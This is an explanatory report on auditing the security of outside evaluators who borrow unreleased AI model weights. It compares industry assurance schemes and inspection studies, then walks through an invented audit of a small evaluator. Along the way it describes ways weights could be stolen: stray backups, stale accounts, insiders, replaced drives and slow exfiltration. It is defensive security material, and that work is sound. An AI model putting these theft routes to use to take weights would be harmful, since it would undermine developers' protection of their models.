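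People disagree about what should replace Phase 2. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that self-attestation had failed and that nothing could substitute for outside verification. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the MorseCorp case gives it some support. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to rely less on assessments of a single moment, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). More than half of the respondents to the request for comments supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems says these include a possible narrower restart of Phase 2 that nobody has approved.

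Large contractors can still demand certificates from their own suppliers, and some are doing so. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, only 23.3% of large contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their suppliers, while 39.5% hadn't decided (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin sells certification, and its respondents may favor certification more than most companies do. AI developers could likewise demand certificates from the outside parties that hold their weights, without waiting for a government to require them.

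### Car prototypes and unreleased films

Carmakers and film studios also lend outsiders things that lose much of their value if they leak early. Both industries have built assurance schemes with levels based on how much a supplier has to prove.

The car industry assesses suppliers' information security through the Trusted Information Security Assessment Exchange (TISAX), which began in 2017. The ENX Association, set up by European carmakers and suppliers, runs it using a catalogue of security questions from the German car industry's association. At assessment level 1, a supplier answers the questions about itself, mostly for its own purposes, because ENX considers these answers too weak to share as a TISAX result. At level 2, an accredited auditor reviews the answers and supporting documents and interviews staff, usually remotely. At level 3, the auditor inspects the premises in person and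 tests whether the supplier does what it has written down. Suppliers that keep prototype parts or vehicles need level 3. The auditor checks, among other things, whether outsiders can see into the workshop, who can enter it and what the supplier does about cameras.

A TISAX result lasts for up to three years, and the supplier decides which carmakers can see it, so an engineering firm can satisfy five carmakers with one inspection. External evaluators often work for several AI developers, so a shared assessment would suit them too. But counting copies of a weights file tells an auditor less than counting physical prototypes in a hall. Even an auditor who finds the expected number of copies may have missed others, because uncounted backups are so common.

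Film studios share unfinished work with hundreds of small companies that do visual effects, sound, subtitles and dubbing. In December 2016 hackers broke into Larson Studios, a sound company in Hollywood. The company paid them about $50,000, but in 2017 they released most of an unaired season of the Netflix series *Orange Is the New Black*. In 2018 the studios' trade association, now called the Motion Picture Association, helped launch the Trusted Partner Network. A company can earn the network's Blue Shield by answering a questionnaire about itself. For a Gold Shield it needs an assessment by an accredited independent assessor and a plan to fix the weaknesses found. Each studio reads the results and decides whether to send its film; the network doesn't pass or fail companies.

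| Scheme | The holder answers for itself | Someone reviews documents | Someone examines the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractors | Score out of 110, in force | No separate level | Outside assessment at Level 2, suspended; some government assessments |
| TISAX | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3, which prototype work requires |
| Trusted Partner Network | Blue Shield | No separate level | Gold Shield |

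Neither TISAX nor the Trusted Partner Network appears to have published figures comparing leaks from assessed and unassessed suppliers. The Trusted Partner Network, the film industry's scheme, has not ended leaks. In August 2024, unfinished episodes of several Netflix series appeared online after someone got into the systems of Iyuno, a subtitling and dubbing company. But one leak is weak evidence about the scheme, because we don't know how many the studios would have suffered without it.

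The two schemes are still evidence of what experienced buyers will pay for. Carmakers accept documents for much of their confidential information but want somebody to visit the workshop where the prototype is. That could be good judgement or habit, since a carmaker that never sees a comparison can't tell whether the visits are worth the money.

### A randomised test of inspection

Comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones is usually misleading. Inspectors often go where something has already gone wrong, which makes inspection look harmful. Companies that ask for an inspection tend to be careful already, which makes it look useful. Choosing at random which companies to inspect avoids both problems.

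Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator picked workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, though it wasn't trying to run an experiment. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used the regulator's records to match 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but didn't. They followed both groups through records of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work.

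Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others. The cost of injuries, meaning medical treatment and replacement wages, fell by 26%. The second figure is less certain because a few severe accidents can account for much of the total. There was no sign that inspected companies lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness, or were more likely to close.

Inspected employers may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, but this would mostly have removed minor claims, because serious injuries such as amputations are hard to hide. Costs fell more than the number of injuries did, so the missing injuries can't all have been minor.

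Both groups in the study had the same legal duties to keep workers safe and faced penalties for breaking the rules, and they differed only in whether they were inspected. This is close to comparing a developer that relies on a contract with one that has the same contract and also sends an inspector. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4%, which means more than nine in ten still occurred.

The figure probably understates the full effect of inspections, because uninspected workplaces knew they might be next and some may have fixed hazards as a result. It may also overstate what an AI developer could achieve. California's inspectors arrive without warning and can fine an employer on the spot, while Mistral's auditors must give six weeks' notice and can only use the remedies in its contract. The study covers dangerous industries in one state and doesn't compare different kinds of inspector, so it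 doesn't show whether a private assessor would have had the same effect.

### Certified, then breached

The strongest evidence against relying on inspectors comes from payment cards. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require every business that handles card numbers to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Small shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Payment processors and the largest shops need a yearly on-site assessment by an accredited assessor and regular network scans. This mature inspection scheme is a better comparison with weights than injuries are, because it protects data a thief can copy.

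Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for about 250,000 businesses, passed its security assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had planted software on its network to record card numbers as they passed through. Prosecutors later put the number stolen at more than 130 million.

The intruders got in at the end of December 2007, about four months before the assessor approved Heartland. They entered through a weakness in a web page on its corporate network and took roughly six months to reach the separate network that handled payments. An inspector who looked only at the machines that store an evaluator's weights could likewise miss a thief working towards them from the office network. The card numbers were also readable as they moved around inside Heartland. The standard required encryption over public networks but not within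 a company's own, so an assessor could have checked every rule and left that weakness in place.

Visa and Heartland disagreed about whether Heartland had been compliant. Visa removed Heartland from its list of approved companies in March 2009, and one of its executives, Ellen Richey, said investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, answered that his assessors had told him for years that the company met the standard, and that their reports had been worthless to him. Heartland had paid its assessor. In a well-known experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors who were also paid by the companies they audited reported falsely low readings.

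Both could be right. Compliance can lapse the day after an assessor leaves, and an assessor can miss an existing fault. But Visa's claim is almost impossible to disprove. The standard requires companies to find and fix weaknesses, so a successful break-in is itself a reason to conclude that a company broke the rules. Investigators who know a thief got in also search much harder than an assessor on a routine visit.

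Two retailers also passed card-security inspections and still had card numbers stolen. Hannaford, a supermarket chain in the north-eastern United States, was certified in February 2008 while malicious software in its stores was collecting what turned out to be 4.2 million card numbers. Target was certified in September 2013. Two months later, thieves used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter its network and took about 40 million card numbers. Target's monitoring software raised alarms during the theft, but its staff didn't act on them in time, a weakness that a certificate would not have revealed.

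These breaches can't show that the assessments were useless, because nobody knows how many thefts they prevented. Verizon, which sells both assessments and breach investigations, provided a little evidence in its 2015 report on the standard. Only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant when assessors checked again less than a year after they had passed. Verizon also said that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when they were breached.

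If compliance made no difference, about 29% of breached companies should have been compliant, and the probability that ten in a row would all be non-compliant would be 0.714¹⁰, or about 3%. This would be good evidence that compliance protects companies only if investigators applied the same test after a breach as before one, and they almost certainly don't. Within a year of passing an inspection, most companies no longer meet every requirement. That figure is more trustworthy, because no breach influenced it.

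### What carries over to weights

The defence cases are the most relevant because they also involve outside companies holding someone else's valuable files under contract. They show that a holder's account of its own security can be very wrong for years. An AI evaluator might be more honest than MorseCorp, and a developer with a few holders can supervise them far more closely than the Pentagon can supervise 80,000 contractors. Still, a developer has little reason to trust a score it hasn't checked.

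The Californian result is harder to apply to model weights. Injuries are frequent and visible, and an employer pays for them through its insurance, so managers find out quickly whether a change has worked. Safety inspectors also have decades of accident records to tell them which hazards matter. Theft of weights is rare, and a skilled thief goes unnoticed. Inspectors of weights therefore have few past thefts to learn from, and could spend a day on a fault that no thief would use. But a holder that gets no warning from experience may learn more from an inspection than a factory manager would.

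The rarity of theft also rules out an experiment like California's. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of uninspected holders lose a model's weights each year and that inspection halves this. The usual formula for the size of a trial, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a leak without and with inspection, and n is the number of holders needed in each group. That gives about 900. If only half of all leaks ever come to light, it gives about 1,800. No developer is likely to have that many holders of its unreleased weights.

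A modest improvement is also worth less here than in a factory, because a leak is irreversible. Preventing one injury in ten is a clear gain even if the other nine still happen, but a single leak of the weights makes the other holders' care largely pointless. Suppose a developer has five holders, each with a 5% chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If inspections cut each holder's chance by 9.4%, as they cut injuries in California, the overall chance falls only to 20.7%. Leaving out one holder lowers it to 18.5%. Inspection would need a much larger effect to be the better choice. For example, halving each holder's chance would lower the overall chance to 11.9%. Small defence contractors have asked the Pentagon for a way to reduce the number of holders. Two of them proposed secure online environments where suppliers could use sensitive files without storing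 them, much as some keepers of health data already provide for researchers.

Payment cards are a closer comparison to weights than injuries are, because thieves can copy card numbers unnoticed. But a bank can cancel and replace a stolen card, and the fraud that follows usually reveals the theft, as when suspicious transactions led Visa to warn Heartland. A developer can't cancel its weights, and someone running them in private creates no transactions to notice. The standard's weaknesses are therefore more serious for weights, especially the long gap between assessments and the narrow focus on the machines that store the protected data.

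Although developers can't count thefts, they can count security faults, which are far more common. A developer with ten holders could inspect five at random in spring and all ten in autumn. If the five inspected in spring had fewer open connections, forgotten backups and old accounts in autumn than the other five, the developer would have some evidence that inspection changes what holders do. With so few holders, only a large difference would stand out, and fewer faults would not prove fewer thefts. But this would be better evidence than the car and film industries seem to have published about their own schemes.

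## How is a security audit of an external evaluator designed?

Before the inspection, the developer decides what it wants to protect, from whom, and which standard the evaluator has to meet. Inspectors need these decisions to know what counts as a security fault. An unlocked office, for example, matters a great deal if a machine inside it holds the weights, but very little if the weights are in a data centre across town.

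No AI developer appears to have published a procedure for auditing an evaluator that holds its weights. The closest guidance is about auditing the developers themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers outside auditors, while *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers a company's own auditors, who report to its board. Much of this advice also applies to evaluators, but an evaluator is far smaller than a developer, may have the weights for only a few weeks, and often holds confidential information from several rival developers.

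This example, including the inspector's findings, is invented to show how the steps fit together. Larkmoor is a company of 12 people that tests AI models. A developer wants Larkmoor to run white-box tests that the developer's own interface can't support, so the developer agrees to lend it the weights, a 1.5-terabyte file, for 20 business days. Larkmoor will keep the file on three servers in a locked cage at a rented data centre, and four of its researchers will work with it.

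### Which attackers the evaluator has to stop

The EU Code, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all refer to the same scale for protecting weights. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it after interviewing 32 experts (RAND, 2024). RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

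| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection | How the organisation tests itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access control; encryption where practical | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; monitoring of every copy | Compulsory external reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Separate machines for weights; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | Continual break-in attempts, some by an expert outside team |
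| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing | Repeated attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from other networks | A search for weaknesses nobody has found yet |

One of the 38 ways to steal weights is to find and take an additional, less secure copy. Larkmoor's copy could easily be less secure than the developer's. RAND's SL3 measures also call for suppliers to be about as secure as the organisation they supply, so a developer that protects its own copy at SL3 should ask the same of Larkmoor.

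SL2 would be cheaper, and a small company could reach it. But RAND left insiders out of SL2 and described them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A customer's employee leaked Miqu, so a developer has good reason to worry about insiders at a holder. SL3, however, expects security staff who have dealt with state-backed hackers, and a 12-person company probably doesn't employ any. Larkmoor's developer settles on SL3 for the servers and for anyone or anything that can reach them, and SL2 for the rest of the company. The known weakness of this compromise is that thieves can start in the office network and work towards the weights, as they did at Heartland.

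RAND offers its lists of measures as information for security teams, not as a standard that a company can pass or fail, so the developer has to turn them into statements that an inspector can find true or false. An inspector can check that "only four named people can log in to the servers, each with a hardware key", but "Larkmoor has strong access control" is too vague to check. The developer can take much of its checklist from NIST SP 800-171, which is on RAND's SL3 list. American defence contractors score themselves on its 110 requirements, and NIST publishes a matching guide for assessors.

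Later work has concentrated on the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for SL5, which RAND had considered out of reach two years earlier. The requirements are meant to withstand an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and several years to spend. They would require each store of weights to be in a single building, on a network with no outside connection, with a two-person rule for the most sensitive areas. A 12-person evaluator can't build that for a month's work. If a model needs SL5, or probably even SL4, the evaluator should work on the developer's machines instead of receiving the weights.

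RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to technical know-how, which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Larkmoor's researchers will learn a lot about the model's architecture from the file, so the developer includes their notes in the audit, although inspectors cannot check what the researchers remember.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Larkmoor sends the developer an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report and asks whether they can replace an inspection. The question is reasonable because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, AI developers obtain the same documents and advertise them on their own websites.

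ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body checks that a company has a working system for identifying its risks, choosing protections and reviewing them. The company decides which offices, teams and systems the certificate covers. It also writes a statement explaining which of the standard's 93 controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. The standard doesn't set how strong an attacker the company should be able to stop.

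For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures, so a reader learns much more from it than from a certificate. But the company writes the description of the system that the accountants examine, and may leave out suppliers such as its data centre.

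A developer should therefore ask for the full SOC 2 report and the ISO scope statement, and compare both with a list of the machines that will hold the weights. Larkmoor's ISO certificate covers its head office. Its SOC 2 report, for the year to June, covers the website where customers read their test results but excludes the data centre. In September, Larkmoor rented the three servers that will hold the weights, so neither document covers them. The developer accepts the documents as evidence about hiring checks and office laptops, and decides to inspect everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly warns that developers' public products may be well protected while their stores of weights are exposed.

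To decide what "everything else" includes, the developer can use a method from Gomez and colleagues, who trace how a disaster would happen step by step, identify the control that should stop it at each step, and audit those controls. A thief at Larkmoor would have to get a login, reach the servers, copy the file and get the copy out, all without anyone noticing. The audit would therefore cover accounts, the network, copying rules, outgoing data and alarms. It would also cover the researchers' laptops. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

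### How sure the developer needs to be

RAND's levels describe how good the security is. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how sure an auditor can be about it. The scales are separate because an auditor could be very sure that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | What auditors of a developer do | What they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
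| AAL-1, limited | Spend a few weeks on one system, relying heavily on the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months on documents, interviews and direct evidence | Faults in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Stay for years, with access to everything and continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
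| AAL-4, very high | Work continuously in several independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers.

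These levels don't fit an evaluator as they stand. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and Larkmoor will have returned the file by then. But a developer is hard to audit largely because of its size, and Larkmoor has only 12 people, 31 computer accounts and 19 machines. An inspector can examine nearly all of it in three days, so there is much less risk of missing something outside a sample. Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, but they are easy when there is only one office and one cage of servers to visit. The developer can therefore combine the interviews and direct evidence of AAL-2 with the surprise visits of AAL-4. This should catch carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, but probably not a well-planned fraud.

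The developer also has more power than most auditors, because it can refuse to send the weights. But Larkmoor is supposed to judge the developer's model, and a developer could use a security inspection to pressure an evaluator whose results it dislikes or to learn what the tests contain. The choice of inspector and limits on what the inspector sees therefore matter. Under the EU Code, a developer needs permission to store or analyse an evaluator's test runs, so the records Larkmoor shares show times, accounts and amounts of data but none of the text.

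One of Larkmoor's 19 machines is a server that holds confidential material for another customer, a rival developer, and Larkmoor's contract with the rival forbids it to let anyone look inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Larkmoor has a good justification, but somebody could still hide a copy of the weights on that server, so the inspector and Larkmoor agree to disconnect the server from the other machines and put a numbered seal on its cabinet until the job is over.

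### Inspecting before the file arrives

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for AI developers, makes it a principle that outside assessors show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they get it. Fixing a security flaw before the weights are transferred causes a delay, but a flaw found afterwards may already have let someone steal them. The evaluator also has a strong reason to fix flaws quickly while it is waiting for the weights.

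The main threat to this step is pressure from the launch date. If the inspector arrives the day before the tests have to start, everyone will want to accept the faults rather than delay. Larkmoor's inspection is therefore 15 business days before the planned transfer.

Three days before the inspection, the developer sends Larkmoor an openly downloadable model padded to 1.5 terabytes. The researchers use it as they will use the real one, and the inspector then checks where it ended up. This rehearsal exposes backups and leftover copies while they contain only a public model.

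| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search the machines and backups for the dummy model | The nightly backup has sent a copy to an outside company, which keeps backups for 35 days | Withhold the weights until Larkmoor takes the servers out of the backup |
| Try every account on the servers | Six people can log in, including the office manager and a contractor who left in spring | Withhold until only the four researchers can |
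| Ask who can install software on the researchers' laptops | An IT support company can, from anywhere | Withhold until the researchers have separate laptops that the company can't reach |
| Ask one researcher to copy the dummy alone, against Larkmoor's two-person rule | The server allows it | Withhold until the server demands a second person's approval |
| Compare the visitor book with the data centre's door records | The book is missing two visits | Send the weights anyway; Larkmoor corrects the book by day 10 |

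The inspector also writes down the serial numbers of all 24 drives in the three servers, which will be useful at the end.

Five business days before the planned transfer, the inspector returns and repeats the four checks that blocked it. Larkmoor has fixed the first three problems. On the fourth, the server now requires a second person's approval before it copies the model, but an administrator can still turn that rule off alone. Larkmoor takes seven days to fix this, and the developer sends the weights two days late. Day 1 is the day the weights arrive.

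If a developer gives way on its first deadline, the evaluator learns that missing one leads only to complaints, even when the developer has said it will withhold access. Letting Larkmoor start on time and finish the repair during the first week would have had this effect, though it would also have saved two days of testing, and the four researchers were all trustworthy, as far as anyone knew.

### Records, interviews and tests

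NIST's guides for assessors describe three ways to gather evidence: examining records, interviewing people and testing controls. Each works best for a different kind of question.

Records can settle questions about the past that tests can't. When the inspector found that the departed contractor could still log in, the login records showed that the account had not been used since spring, so Larkmoor had to fix the fault but had no break-in to investigate. Records are reliable only if they are protected from editing, however. Two of Larkmoor's researchers are also its administrators and could edit the login records, including records of their own logins. The inspector believed the records in this case because the contractor couldn't edit them. From day 1 the servers also send a copy of each record, as it is made, to a machine that the developer controls.

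Interviews give the decisive evidence on things that no computer records and on what people would do in a situation that hasn't happened. The inspector asks Larkmoor's four researchers separately what they would do if an alarm reported at 3 a.m. that data was leaving a server. Two would phone the director, one would switch the server off, and one didn't know there was an alarm. The inspector asks Larkmoor to write a one-page instruction and rehearse it once before the transfer. Anonymity is harder to promise at Larkmoor than at a large company, because a remark from "one of the researchers" could have come from only four people. If a researcher admits to a shortcut, the inspector should look for independent evidence of it and report that evidence instead of the admission.

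Testing can show conclusively whether a technical control works now. Larkmoor had a written two-person rule for copying the model, and all four researchers said they followed it. They probably did, but the server would have let any one of them, or a thief with one of their logins, copy the model alone. A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one, because it covers only the attack the inspector thought of, on the day the inspector tried it.

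Gomez and colleagues warn that an audit without interviews and incident records can judge only how a control is designed. They cite Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had a risk register and written policies for handling security incidents, but attackers used known weaknesses that it had left unrepaired.

### How often to look

Internal auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, according to Gomez and colleagues. Even a rapid, unscheduled review takes them six to eight weeks, which is longer than Larkmoor will have the file. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers the more useful rule of checking each thing as often as it changes. The building, the staff vetting and the support contracts at Larkmoor change slowly, so the inspector checks them once, before the transfer. The inspector checks again when a new researcher joins, a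 machine is replaced or a security incident occurs. Logins and outgoing data change every minute and need continuous monitoring.

The same paper suggests that an auditor's approval should lapse when the facts behind it change. Larkmoor's approval lists three servers, four researchers and four laptops. If Larkmoor wants to add a fifth researcher on day 8, it needs the inspector's agreement before that person can access the servers.

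The inspector checks every machine at Larkmoor except the sealed server, because a sample could easily miss a single bad one and checking them all takes only a few hours. Sampling makes more sense for the login records, which have about 2,600 entries for the previous 90 days. A program flags logins at odd hours or from unfamiliar places, and the inspector picks another 40 at random and asks the researchers to explain them. The inspector has to choose the 40, because Larkmoor could leave out logins it didn't want the inspector to see.

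Visits before and after the loan are announced, because the inspector needs the staff to be there and the data centre to open the cage. Visits during the 20 days are unannounced, because surprise matters more then. If the contract promised exactly two surprise visits, Larkmoor could relax after the second, so a computer decides each morning, with a one-in-ten chance of a visit that day. This produces two visits on average, with a 12% chance of none (0.9²⁰). The data centre has to put the inspector on its visitor list beforehand, or the guards will stop the inspector at the front desk and spoil the surprise. In the example, the computer picks days 6 and 15.

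A fault that lasts five business days has a 41% chance of coinciding with such a visit, and a thief could copy the model over an ordinary office connection in a few hours. The most important protection between visits is therefore a limit on how fast data can leave the servers. RAND introduces such hardware limits at SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues want them around every store of weights, so that even an intruder who has beaten all the other defences can't get the file out.

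At Larkmoor's limit of 1 megabit per second, the 1.5-terabyte file would take 139 days to copy out. At most about 300 gigabytes, a fifth of the model, could get out during the four-week loan. A thief could first shrink the file by rounding its numbers, but a copy a quarter of the size would still take 35 days. A copy an eighth of the size would take more than two weeks, which fits within the loan, but it would probably work much worse, and the connection would have to run at its limit day and night without anyone investigating.

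RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others said they didn't work and would seriously disrupt legitimate use. Disruption is less of a concern for an evaluator, which has no customers to serve from these machines. One megabit per second still allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, more than enough for test results in text form. Recordings of the model's internal states can be far larger, so Larkmoor analyses them on the servers and leaves them there. The limit doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out, so Larkmoor also seals the servers' spare sockets, and the inspector checks the seals at each visit.

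### Grades, deadlines and suspension

Before the inspection, when nobody knows which faults will turn up, both sides should agree on how serious each kind of fault is. Otherwise, a list of faults is hard to act on. Larkmoor's contract has four grades of severity.

| Grade | Meaning | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An unauthorised person could take weights now | Withhold the file | Suspend access at once |
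| Serious | One more mistake would make that possible | Withhold the file | Fix within one business day, or suspend access |
| Moderate | A theft would be harder to notice or trace | Send the file | Fix within five business days |
| Minor | The protection is sound but the paperwork is wrong | Send the file | Fix within ten business days |

The deadlines for repairs have to be short because the file is on loan only briefly. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding about a company that deletes incident records before investigators can use them. They grade it "medium" and make the repair due in the first quarter of the year. At Larkmoor, a deadline like that could fall after the file had been returned. Their format is still worth copying because it gives each finding a grade, a likely effect, a recommendation, the company's reply, a date and a named person responsible for the repair.

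On day 6 the inspector arrives unannounced and finds a second file of 1.5 terabytes on one of the test servers. A researcher had fine-tuned the model and saved the new version outside the encrypted storage. The server's login still protects it, so the inspector grades the fault as serious. Larkmoor moves the file into encrypted storage that afternoon, deletes the unencrypted copy, and keeps its access.

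At 2 a.m. on day 11, an alarm goes off because a test server is sending data out at the maximum rate. The researcher on call disconnects the server after 20 minutes and phones the developer within the hour. A program on the server had crashed and was sending part of the machine's memory to the program's maker. Larkmoor had allowed connections to that company's address so that updates could arrive. The memory could have contained weights, so the fault is critical and the developer suspends access. At most 150 megabytes had left, or one ten-thousandth of the model, which would be of almost no use to anyone. Larkmoor blocks the address, the software company confirms in writing that it has deleted the data, and access resumes the next day. The developer can accept this confirmation without checking it because little harm would result if the company had kept the data.

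To suspend access, the developer can refuse to supply the decryption key that the servers must fetch whenever they start. But this doesn't stop a model that is already running in memory, and an unencrypted copy like the one from day 6 would work without the key. Larkmoor's contract therefore requires it to switch the servers off on request, and the developer checks its own copy of the records to see that they have stopped.

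The contract also has to say what happens to lost time. If Larkmoor lost a day of testing with every suspension, its staff would have a reason to keep quiet about faults. Larkmoor therefore gets the day back if it reports the fault before the inspector finds it. It reported the alarm, so its access runs until day 21. The inspector finds no faults on day 15.

### Closing out

The close-out inspection takes two days and is the developer's last good chance to find a copy of the weights. The developer destroys its key only after the search, so the inspector can still open any encrypted file that turns up.

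| Day | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Try every account on the servers, including those that programs use | An account for running tests overnight still works | Larkmoor deletes it while the inspector waits |
| 22 | Search the machines for large files and check the seal on the rival's server | 400 gigabytes of recorded internal states; seal intact | Larkmoor deletes the recordings and keeps its written results |
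| 22 | Ask the backup company to restore the dummy model | It can't, because the backup expired on schedule; it has no later backups of the servers | Accept |
| 23 | Destroy the developer's key, then try to open the encrypted file | The file won't open | Accept |
| 23 | Compare the drives with the list of 24 serial numbers | One drive is missing from the storage server | Investigate |
| 23 | Shred the drives from the test servers | The inspector watches and ticks off each serial number | Accept |

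The dummy model also tests whether old backups expire. The inspector deliberately left it in the backup company's storage, and it disappeared after 35 days. A statement from the backup company would have shown only that old backups are supposed to expire.

Destroying the key is the most powerful step because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any the inspector failed to find. It works only if nobody has saved the key and the copy was never decrypted. The file from day 6 was outside the encrypted storage for a while, so destroying the key doesn't protect whatever remains of it. Deleting a file from a solid-state drive can leave traces in spare parts of the chip that ordinary software can't reach, and overwriting the drive may miss them too. The developer therefore pays for new drives and shreds the ones from the test servers.

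The missing drive had failed on day 9, and a technician at the data centre had replaced it and posted it back to the manufacturer under the warranty, as usual. The terms of the approval required Larkmoor to report the replacement, but nobody there had thought of a broken drive as a copy of the weights. The inspector who visited on day 15 hadn't counted the drives. The missing drive came from the storage server, where everything was encrypted, so the developer treats its contents as unreadable and asks the manufacturer to destroy it. For the next evaluator, the developer requires failed drives to stay in the cage and inspectors to count the drives at every visit.

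Larkmoor signs its deletion certificate only now. The certificate lists the files, accounts and drives that the inspector has checked. The inspector's report follows the outline in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The inspector concludes that no readable copy of the weights remains on the 18 machines searched. The report excludes the contents of the rival's server, the missing drive and the researchers' homes.

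## Who should inspect an evaluator, and who should pay?

The inspector who visited Larkmoor, the fictional evaluator, could have worked for the developer, for Larkmoor or for someone else. An inspector on the developer's staff could delay the tests over a trivial fault, and might learn what Larkmoor does for the developer's rivals.

Developers already have a lot of power over evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings, because developers take part in outside testing voluntarily and can decline to share the next model. A failed security inspection would give a developer a respectable reason to exclude a critic. No public account describes a developer doing this, but evaluators' contracts are usually confidential, so a case could easily stay hidden. A developer could also be too lenient and overlook security problems if it wants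 an evaluator's endorsement before a launch.

### Four possible inspectors

| Inspector | Access | Skill | Incentive | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's security team | Whatever the evaluator accepts in return for the weights | Knows the file and its likely thieves best | Would suffer from a leak, but may want a fast launch or a quieter critic | Poor, because it may see the tests and rivals' material |
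| A firm the evaluator hires | Nearly everything, within a scope the evaluator sets | Usually good on office networks, less so on AI hardware | Wants the evaluator to hire it again | Good, because it reports to the evaluator |
| An assessor assigned and paid from a common fund | Whatever the fund's rules require | Depends on which firms join the pool | Has no client to please, but may do as little work as possible | Good, if the assessor has no ties to a developer |
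| A government body | Needs consent, or a new law | Knows most about foreign spies, but may lack staff | Wants to prevent theft, but may care what the evaluator publishes | Good against rivals, though the state learns a great deal |

A developer that insists on using its own staff could limit the damage by using a practice from company mergers. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members may see another company's secrets but take no part in decisions that those secrets could influence. A clean team inspecting Larkmoor would tell the developer's managers only which faults endanger the weights. Larkmoor's other customers would still have to trust a competitor to keep the team separate from its decision-makers, and many would probably refuse.

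A firm that the evaluator hires avoids this problem but creates another. Heartland's chief executive complained that assessors paid by his company had approved it for years. The evaluator can also choose what the firm looks at. The common fund is meant to solve both problems, and is the only one of the four arrangements that researchers have tested against an alternative in a large experiment.

### The Gujarat experiment

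In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report.

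Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles, and randomly assigned about half to the new system in 2009 and 2010. The rest kept the old one.

In the new scheme, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the researchers' estimate of the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors had therefore probably not taken them all. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked one in five of the new scheme's readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's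 visit. In the second year the fund also rewarded accuracy, as measured by the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

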